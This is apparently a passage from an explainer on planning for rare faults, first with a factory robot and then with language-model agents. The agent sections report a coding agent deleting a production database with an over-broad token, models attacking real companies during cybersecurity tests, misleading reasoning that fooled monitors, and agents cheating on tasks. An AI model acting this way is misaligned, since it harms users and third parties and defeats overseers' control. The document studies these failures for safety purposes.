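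A blocked workstation is different because every attempt fails for the same reason. Suppose someone leaves a pallet in front of workstation 1. The robot tries to dock, stays in the corridor, looks up its state and finds the same instruction. Every attempt is safe, so the state rules do not end the loop. When the battery runs low, the robot recharges and starts trying again. It will continue indefinitely unless someone moves the pallet.

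The engineer can break the loop by adding a variable that records whether access to workstation 1 is open or blocked. The monitoring program sets it to blocked after three failed attempts. The engineer then makes open access a precondition of move_to_workstation_1 and adds an action, call_operator, whose nominal effect is open access. The new variable doubles the number of states. The fairness assumption now applies to call_operator. When a pallet blocks the way, asking the operator to remove it is more likely to work than having the robot try again.

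A limit on retries is also useful when the assumption holds, because each attempt gives the action's rarer effects another chance to occur. A robot that retries a transfer 500 times overnight risks a jam as often as it normally would in five days.

### The cost of excessive caution

An alternative effect can rule out an action no matter how rarely the effect occurs. Suppose the engineer adds a variable for whether a person is near the belt and a state rule that the belt must be off when someone is. Someone could walk up during a transfer, so the engineer also gives receive_workpiece the alternative effect (belt on, person near). The action now fails the check in every state. Since the robot has no other way to get a piece, Tumato returns no policy.

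The engineer could add a light curtain that stops the belt when someone approaches. This would change the effect to "belt off, person near", which the state rule permits. Deleting the entry would leave the danger in place, and the planner would no longer account for it.

A remote outcome can also block the policy through a state that the robot should never reach. Suppose the engineer adds an alternative effect to stop_conveyor, that the belt keeps running after the stop command. At a workstation this is harmless, because the belt may run there and the robot can try again. In the corridor, stop_conveyor no longer passes the check, but the robot can still drive to workstation 2. At the charger, it has no safe action left:

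- stop_conveyor could leave the belt running at the charger.
- move_to_corridor would take the running belt into the corridor.
- charge would keep the robot at the charger with the belt running.

Only an outside force could put the robot at the charger with its belt running, but Tumato requires an action for that situation too. One unlikely effect of one action therefore leaves the whole factory without a policy. The engineer can exclude the four states where this happens (the battery and load have two values each), but the robot then has no instructions if it ends up in one of them. A separate switch that cuts the belt's power would be safer, though the engineer would have to assume that it never fails.

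Part of the problem is that Tumato must restore safety in a single step. Repeating stop_conveyor would almost certainly stop the belt within a few attempts, but the check covers only the next state. Vermaelen suggests future versions could allow several successive actions to restore safety.

Tumato also gives all state rules the same weight. If every available action could break some rule, it returns no policy, even if one action risks a scratched workpiece and the others risk an injured hand. Vermaelen proposes weighting the rules by severity. Until a planner supports this, the engineer can start with the rules against injuries, confirm that a policy exists, and then add the rules against minor damage one at a time, dropping any that leaves the robot without a policy.

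Tumato avoids forbidden states but ignores durations and costs, so it can't decide whether a precaution is worth the time it takes. If the engineer declares a blocked conveyor unsafe, Tumato forbids every transfer that could cause a blockage. Otherwise, the chance of a blockage doesn't affect which action it chooses. Several other planning methods can weigh such outcomes without precise probabilities, or at least limit how many a plan has to cover.

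### Planning for at most k faults

Some systems have no policy that always reaches the goal, because every backup could fail at once. In *Fault Tolerant Planning*, Jensen, Veloso and Bryant (2004) instead look for a plan that reaches the goal as long as no more than k faults occur, for a fixed k. They compare this to a twin-engine aircraft, which can recover if one engine fails but perhaps not if both do.

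Their model gives each action one primary effect, which corresponds to the nominal effect, and any number of faults, which correspond to alternative effects. It also adds a counter to the state that increases by one with each fault. Once the counter reaches k, only primary effects can occur. A *k-fault tolerant plan* must reach the goal in every run that this model permits.

Finding an ordinary plan first and then adding a recovery from each fault can fail, because some faults may have no recovery, and the planner then has to find a different main plan. For k = 1, one of the paper's algorithms builds a main plan and a recovery plan together, working backwards from the goal. It adds an action to the main plan only if the recovery plan already covers every state that a fault in that action could produce. If no action qualifies, it extends the recovery plan by another step and tries again.

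This approach is better than Tumato's when faults are permanent. Jensen and colleagues tested it on a model of a steel plant in Ghent, where iron goes through three treatments. Two of the treatments have two machines each, and any of these four machines can break down permanently. If both machines for one treatment break down, retrying won't produce the steel, so a planner that has to cover every combination of faults finds no policy. A one-fault tolerant plan can use the second machine when the first breaks down.

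Some equipment may be unable to recover from even one fault. Jensen and colleagues modeled NASA's Deep Space One spacecraft but could include only two of the original four types of error, because the electrical system did not have enough redundancy to recover from the others. Engineers can use such planning failures to find where a machine needs a backup.

*Fault Tolerant Planning* (Domshlak, 2013) gives an example of how plans change with k. A robot must drive to a destination along a route with two risky segments. On each, it may get a flat tyre and either reach the end of the segment anyway or stay where it was. One spare tyre lies on the way and another requires a detour. With k = 0, the robot drives straight there. With k = 1, it picks up the spare on the way, and with k = 2, it makes the detour first to collect both. No plan covers three faults, because the robot could get three flat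 tyres before leaving the start of the first risky segment. The fairness assumption does not help, since every failed attempt uses up a tyre.

Domshlak also shows that k-fault planning is no harder, in terms of worst-case memory, than planning with fully predictable actions if each action has only one primary effect. Planning for every possible combination of outcomes can be much harder. If every action has a primary effect, a policy that depends only on the current state is enough, so the robot doesn't need to keep count of faults.

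In one set of tests, Domshlak generated 30 tasks in which a robot had to cross a grid with risky segments and ten spare tyres. Only one task had a plan that covered every possible failure. He ran two programs to look for fault-tolerant plans. One worked directly on the model with the fault counter, and the other worked on a translation into a problem with predictable actions. The table shows how many of the 30 tasks each program solved within ten minutes, either by finding a plan or by proving that none existed.

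| Faults to cover | Direct method | After translation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 30 |
| 2 | 5 | 27 |
| 4 | 3 | 28 |

The engineer still has to choose k, and an upper limit on the fault rate can help. A delivery by the factory robot takes six actions. If each has a fault at most once in 1,000 executions and the faults are independent, the probability of two or more faults in one delivery is at most about

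15 × 0.001² = 0.000015,

because six actions form 15 pairs. At 100 deliveries a day, this is at most one delivery with two faults every 22 months or so. A plan for one fault would then be enough if an operator can deal with the remaining cases. If a worn belt can cause both faults, however, the calculation is far too optimistic.

Counting faults gives common and rare faults the same weight. A stuck workpiece early in a run could use up the whole allowance of k faults, leaving the robot unprepared for a blocked conveyor later. Domshlak's version lets the modeller count some effects as more than one fault, which gives a rough ranking without probabilities. But the planner ignores any effect that counts as more than k faults, so the engineer should never give an injury a high count merely because it is rare.

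*Fault-Tolerant Planning Under Uncertainty* uses the same limit to save computing time in a model that does include fault probabilities. Considering every possible error greatly increases the number of states the system can reach and slows the planner. Planning for a bounded number of faults and continuing to plan during execution can give nearly optimal performance.

### Ignoring unlikely branches

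*Epsilon-safe planning* looks for a plan that succeeds with probability at least 1 − ε. The planner can leave outcomes without a response if their total probability is at most ε. This requires only an upper limit on that total, which is easier to get from a log than the probability of each outcome.

Suppose again that 20 known outcomes could interrupt a transfer and that none of them occurred in 3,000 transfers. The upper limit on the probability that any of the 20 occurs in a transfer is then 0.001, the same as the limit for each one separately. Adding the separate limits would give 0.02 instead. If ε is 0.001 per transfer, the planner can ignore all 20.

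The engineer has to consider the length of operation when choosing ε. At 100 transfers a day, a total rate of 0.001 per transfer means somebody has to rescue the robot about every ten days. This may be acceptable if the problem is a jam that takes five minutes to clear. The threshold does not reflect severity, so the engineer should not apply it to outcomes that could injure someone.

### Counting the gaps in a plan

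Garland and Lesh proposed a way to compare plans when the modeller is unsure what some actions require or do. The modeller marks the uncertain preconditions and effects as possible, without giving probabilities. A program then lists each plan's *risks*, which are the ways one of these uncertain preconditions or effects could make the plan fail. It ranks plans with fewer risks higher.

Suppose the factory robot can either receive a piece directly or have the workstation weigh it first and hold it back if it is too heavy. If the robot receives it directly, the piece may be too heavy for the belt or may fall through the gap at the dock. Weighing it first leaves only the risk of falling through the gap. Anything that makes the second plan fail would also make the first fail, so weighing first is at least as reliable whatever the probabilities are.

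A count is much weaker evidence if the plans have different risks. If an arm lifts the piece onto the robot, the only risk might be that the arm drops it, but this could happen more often than the two combined risks of receiving the piece directly. A dropped piece also counts the same as a crushed hand. The engineer should therefore compare the lists of risks and use the count only to break ties.

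Unlike Tumato's safety check, a ranking still produces a plan when every plan carries some risk. This is useful when the robot has to act and the worst result is a failed delivery.

### Intervals instead of probabilities

In a Markov decision process with probability intervals, each outcome has a lower and an upper limit instead of a single probability. A cautious planner assumes the worst probabilities within these limits and chooses the action that then costs least:

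V(s) = min over a of max over P of Σ P(s′ | s, a) · [cost(s, a, s′) + V(s′)].

To find the maximum for an action, the planner first sets every outcome's probability to its lower limit. It then raises the probabilities to their upper limits one at a time, starting with the worst outcome, until the total reaches one.

The shortcut from the earlier calculation shows why it is useful to have an interval for the blockage rate. The shortcut skips a 10-second check before each transfer. The check prevents a blockage that would cause a 10,000-second delay, so skipping it saves time on average if the blockage rate is below 0.001. The table compares the cautious planner's decisions when it has different information about the rate.

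| Information about blockages | Highest rate considered | Worst expected loss without the check | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are possible | 1 | 10,000 seconds | Check |
| One in 3,000 transfers, 95% interval | 0.0019 | 19 seconds | Check |
| One in 10,000 transfers, 95% interval | 0.00056 | 5.6 seconds | Skip the check |

Without a limit on the probability of a blockage, the worst case is that every unchecked transfer ends in one, so the planner always keeps the check. The interval from 3,000 transfers reduces the worst expected loss by a factor of more than 500, but the planner still keeps the check. With the interval from 10,000 transfers, the planner skips the check, because doing so saves at least 4.4 seconds per transfer on average for any probability in the interval.

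When the interval includes the break-even rate, the decision depends on how cautious the planner is. After one blockage in 3,000 transfers, skipping the check could lose up to 8.6 seconds per transfer, while keeping it could waste up to 9.9. A planner that minimises its maximum regret would therefore skip the check, while one that minimises its worst expected loss would keep it. Either choice is defensible if a blockage only causes a delay. If it could hurt someone, keeping the check is clearly better, because it wastes at most about ten seconds per transfer.

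Planning with intervals becomes too pessimistic when the model contains many outcomes. If each of 20 possible blockages has an upper probability limit of 0.001 and delays a transfer by 10,000 seconds, the planner sets all 20 to their upper limits and calculates an expected delay of 200 seconds per transfer. Merging them into one outcome with an upper limit of 0.001 reduces this to 10 seconds. The engineer can merge them only if the same response works for all of them, since the planner will treat them as one.

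The model also needs to allow for outcomes that nobody has listed. In the earlier log of 20,000 transfers, the chance that the next transfer would show a new type of outcome had a rough upper limit of 0.0006. The engineer could add an outcome called "something else", using this limit as its probability and the loss from a typical long stoppage as its loss. If that loss were also 10,000 seconds, the added outcome would raise the expected loss of a transfer by at most about 6 seconds. Adding it would not protect anyone from an unlisted danger, because the planner cannot check an unknown outcome against a state rule.

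A planner can combine state rules and intervals by first removing every action that could break a state rule and then comparing the expected costs of the rest. The factory robot's planner would rule out any transfer with someone near the belt because it could injure a hand, however unlikely that is. It would then use the limit on the blockage rate to decide whether to check a piece before a permitted transfer. The engineer has to decide which outcomes to forbid and which to count as costs. A piece falling on an empty floor could be treated either way, depending on whether the factory would accept one such fall every few months to save ten seconds per transfer.

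## Rare unintended outcomes with language-model agents

A *language-model agent* is a language model that can use tools, such as a web browser or a computer's command line, to carry out a task. An engineer can list the alternative effects of each of the factory robot's eight actions, but can't do the same for every command an agent could write, because the number of possible commands is unlimited. The same command may also be harmless on one computer and disastrous on another.

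Searching for unintended outcomes is in one respect easier with language-model agents than with factory machines, because a developer can run an agent thousands of times without any physical equipment. But test tasks may not resemble the tasks people later give the agent. Developers also replace their models often, so the old counts come from a system that is no longer in use.

### A deleted database

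On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the customer database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. According to Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously*, the agent was working in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a problem with its credentials and tried to fix it on its own. It used an access token that PocketOS had intended for a limited purpose but that gave broad permissions at the company's cloud provider. A single request deleted the storage volume, with no confirmation step. The backups were on the same volume, and the latest usable restore point was months old. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that the deletion took nine seconds and that some rental firms could not find bookings for customers arriving to collect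 their cars.

The deletion request had its nominal effect of deleting what it was supposed to delete, so the outcome was unintended only relative to the task. For an agent, the engineer should therefore treat the whole task as the action. If the task is "Finish this job in staging", the nominal effect is that the job is finished, and one alternative effect is that the production data are deleted.

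The list becomes finite if the engineer starts from what the agent can reach. Suppose an agent has access to source code, a test database, a production database, backups and email. The engineer asks what would happen if the agent read, changed or deleted each one, or sent it to an outsider. This gives 20 entries, however many commands exist. At PocketOS, anyone doing this exercise would have had to check what the token permitted.

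The engineer can then write state rules, such as "a recent backup exists in a place the agent cannot change", but something other than the model has to enforce them. Techzine points out that the safety rules in the agent's prompts and configuration were not enforceable, and that separate permissions would have preserved the backups whatever the agent did.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

An agent's operational log is its *transcript*, which contains the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents it had found in transcripts. All four occurred during cybersecurity tests in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but because of a configuration error it did.

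| Model | What it did to real systems | What ended the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data and deleted records | The company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The public repository removed the package within an hour |
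| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | The model concluded that the target was real and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Entered a third party's computer, changed settings and read one person's data | The run reached its length limit |

Nobody noticed these incidents when they happened. Anthropic began searching for them on 23 July, two days after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic examined 141,006 runs and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. The two affected organisations that it reached had not detected anything, so waiting for complaints would not have uncovered the incidents.

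The first search relied on an AI agent to find the relevant transcripts, and it missed a set from tests that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator. They contained the fourth incident, which dated from January. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

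The records show that a model can do these things during a test, which is enough for an entry on the list, but they do not give a usable probability. Dividing the six runs in the first search by 141,006 gives a rate of about 1 in 23,500, but four of the six were repetitions of one test against the same company, so there were only three separate events. The denominator is also wrong, because the outcome could occur only where the network was open. Most of the 481 million transcripts are irrelevant for the same reason.

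### Replaying a decision

A developer can restart a model from any point in a transcript, change one piece of evidence and compare the results. Anthropic calls this *resampling*. An engineer cannot do the same with a jammed conveyor, because there is no way to return it to the moment before the jam.

When Anthropic replayed moments from one Opus 4.7 run unchanged, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding a registration record showing that the business had existed for years barely changed the rate (67%). A notice that access was not permitted reduced it to 23%, and nearly all of those actions were reading without changing anything. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced it to zero. In its reasoning, the model had already described the company as real but had not addressed whether it had permission.

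Resampling also showed that one favourable result was lucky. In July, Anthropic had cited a transcript in which the research model stopped as one reason for cautious optimism. When researchers replayed that moment, the same model stopped only about 5.5% of the time.

In its July account, Anthropic had also attributed the incidents mainly to faulty test equipment, because the models' reasoning described the internet as part of a simulation. By September, it had concluded that it should not have relied so heavily on the models' explanations. Mythos 5 kept attacking when researchers made it clearer that its surroundings were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as a combination of biased reasoning and recklessness. An engineer who reads transcripts should therefore treat a model's stated reason as one piece of evidence about the cause,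 like an operator's recollection of a jam.

Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first signs of internet access. It has since added monitors that halt a run when a model probes the limits of its environment, extended its after-the-fact transcript review to nearly all internal agent work, and set requirements for outside companies that test its models without safeguards. It is also expanding training that rewards models for accepting failure on impossible tasks. Better isolation alone would not have been enough, because *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) mentions a separate incident in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a UK AI Security Institute test that deliberately gave it internet access.

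### Models that read transcripts

No team of people can read millions of transcripts, so developers use language models as reviewers. A transcript can mislead these reviewers. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because it accepted Mythos 5's reasoning that nothing real was at stake. When researchers removed the reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50%. The reasoning helped in the case of the research model, whose attack the monitor would probably have missed if the model had not written about the harm. It is therefore safer to review each transcript both with and without the reasoning.

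Users' reactions can also help a reviewer decide where to look. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI uses the reactions of ChatGPT users. Models search past conversations for signs that a user's mood has worsened, and then judge whether ChatGPT did something wrong. Conversations with these signs were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of OpenAI's rules for its models. In one, a user asked for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data, without making clear whether it should clear some cells or remove whole rows. ChatGPT wrote code that removed whole rows, without asking or making a backup, and the user reported losing all the data.

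This method does not require a list of failures in advance, but it is less suitable for agents that work alone for hours, because there is no user whose mood could change. It also misses harm to people outside the conversation.

Some reviews measure how often a behavior occurs. Anthropic found that in about 1 in 4,000 of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless, dishonest or destructive and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. The environments were simulated, so no harm resulted. These episodes were near misses for the later incident, but Anthropic was not tracking biased reasoning closely at the time.

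Public collections of incidents are useful for adding outcome types, but they don't include a count of runs in which nothing went wrong. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intention. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, contains 3,607 unverified reports from public posts, 622 of them about destructive actions. A language model rated 121 of the reports as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm.

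### Red teams and hazard scenarios

For language models, the closest equivalent to a hazard workshop is a *red team*, a group of people who try to make a system misbehave. Experts also write scenarios involving hazards, and developers test new models in them before release.

Anthropic did such testing before the incidents and had already seen milder forms of both problems. In a simulated business, for example, one model called price-fixing unethical and then rationalised doing it. But nobody had written a scenario that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no permitted solution. The experts knew about the type of behaviour but not the conditions that would make it severe.

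After Anthropic wrote that scenario, the behaviour was easy to produce. In 150 simulated runs, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action 82% of the time. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs. Like the blockage rate among heavy workpieces, these rates apply only under certain conditions. Anthropic does not know how often those conditions arise in use, so it cannot calculate an overall rate. The rates are also probably higher than they would be in a fixed environment, because an automated tester was trying to provoke the behaviour.

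The same test shows why counts from one model version do not apply to another. Opus 4.6 took a severely harmful action in 21% of runs, so a developer who assumed the same rate for Mythos 5 would have been wrong by a factor of four.

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, compared pre-release tests with what happened after release for several of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. One set of tests, Challenging Prompts, consists of real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. Like a red team's attacks, these requests were selected because they are likely to cause trouble. As an alternative, the researchers took an ordinary sample of past conversations, removed the last answer from each and had the new model write its own. A grading model then counted the misbehaviour in the new answers.

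The comparison covered kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5 after release. Predictions from the ordinary conversations were right about whether the frequency would rise or fall 12 times out of 13. Predictions from the difficult prompts were right 7 times out of 13, hardly better than chance. A collection of difficult cases can show that a failure is possible, but the share of cases that fail depends on how people chose them.

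Replaying conversations also produced large errors. Williams and colleagues predicted that calculator hacking, a form of cheating, would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 responses from GPT-5.4, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how the tools behaved. For GPT-5.4 as a whole, the method scored no better on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same, because many rates barely changed.

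The method also cannot detect very rare outcomes. Williams and colleagues put the limit for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 0.003% of responses, and misbehaviour just below that limit would still happen about 30,000 times in a billion responses. They still consider tests with difficult prompts crucial for such cases, and OpenAI uses the simulation alongside red-teaming. The study's main comparison also replayed only one response at a time from ChatGPT conversations, so the method's accuracy may not extend to an agent that works through thousands of steps.

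### Forecasting rare behaviour

Researchers have tried to calculate probabilities that are too small to count. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, defined the problem as estimating

Pr[C(M(x)) = 1],

where x is an input drawn at random from some distribution, M(x) is the model's output, and C equals 1 if the output shows the unwanted behaviour. For very small probabilities, ordinary sampling almost always gives a count of zero. Wu and Hilton studied a very simple case, in which the model always produces its most likely next token (a word or part of a word) and the behaviour is one particular token.

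*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes a later method for estimating probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹. It breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies their conditional probabilities. Suppose a tenth of inputs reach a first level of closeness to the unwanted output, a tenth of those reach a second, and so on for six levels. The product is 10⁻⁶, and a few thousand samples per level may be enough to estimate it. The method requires a score for how close each output came to the unwanted one. If the unwanted output is a single token, the number the model computes for that token can be the score, but it is much harder to score how close an agent came to deleting a database.

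Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, allow longer outputs and a wider range of behaviour. They start from each query's *elicitation probability* p, the chance that the model's answer shows the behaviour. When the behaviour is giving one specific answer, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model assigns to the words in that answer, even if p is tiny. Otherwise, they repeat the query many times and count how often the behaviour appears.

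Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest p. Jones and colleagues give each query the score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a higher score, extreme value theory (the statistics of the largest values in a sample) suggests that among the worst queries

log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the score that only one query in n should exceed.

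For example, suppose that p is at least 10⁻⁶ for the worst 1% of queries and at least 10⁻⁴ for the worst 0.1%. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. According to the fitted line, it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to about 2.7 and then 1.8. The worst of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, even though the worst query in a test of 1,000 would probably not produce it much more often than once in 10,000 attempts.

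Jones and colleagues used 900 queries for dangerous chemical and biological information to forecast the highest p among 90,000 such queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten and 34% were too low. The average error was a factor of about 50. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that missed by more than a factor of ten were typically wrong by a factor of thousands.

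They also forecast how often different instructions to a model would make it choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. Their forecasts of the highest probability of such an answer were off by 0.05 on average, but by 0.14 on questions where no instruction in the test had made the harmful answer the more likely one. Developers most need forecasts in those cases. The questions were artificial and multiple-choice, and an agent may act differently when it isn't choosing between two given answers.

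Jones and colleagues also found that a model can be likely to show the behaviour at least once over many queries even if no single query is likely to produce it.

The forecasts assume that the test queries come from the same distribution as later ones, which stops being true when attackers adapt or people find new uses for a model. The line is fitted to only ten values, so another sample of queries can give a different forecast. The test may also be too small to reach the region where the values follow a straight line. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for deployments up to about a thousand times larger than the test, but a popular model answers billions of queries a day.

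The method has two further limits when applied to agents. It cannot reveal an unforeseen outcome, because someone has to name the behaviour before anyone can measure p. It also takes a lot of agent time when each attempt is long. The runs in Anthropic's four incidents each lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. Running 100 tasks of that length 100 times each would take at least 100,000 hours and would still detect only values of p above roughly 1%.

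### Cheating that is common enough to count

Some unwanted behaviour is frequent enough to measure directly. In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using.

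The table combines figures from Gray Swan, TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* and iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. The last column shows the average number of runs needed to observe 100 cases, which is enough for a relative standard error of 10% or less if the runs are independent.

| Model | Runs with cheating | Runs needed for 100 cases |
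|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 12,500 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | 2,400 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | 1,250 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% | 540 |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 200 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% | 160 |

Even 12,500 short runs of a software agent are feasible, and a developer can repeat them for each new version. The rates are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan wrote, so an engineer should measure the rate again on the tasks the agent will do.

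A planner can use such a number to decide which precautions to take. Suppose checking a finished task takes two minutes and always reveals cheating, while undetected cheating takes an hour to repair. Checking then saves time on average if the agent cheats on more than one task in 30, or 3.3%. If the rates in the table held for these tasks, checking would be worthwhile for every model listed except GPT-6.2 Astra. If cheating could instead destroy production data, the engineer should keep the protected backup for all six models.
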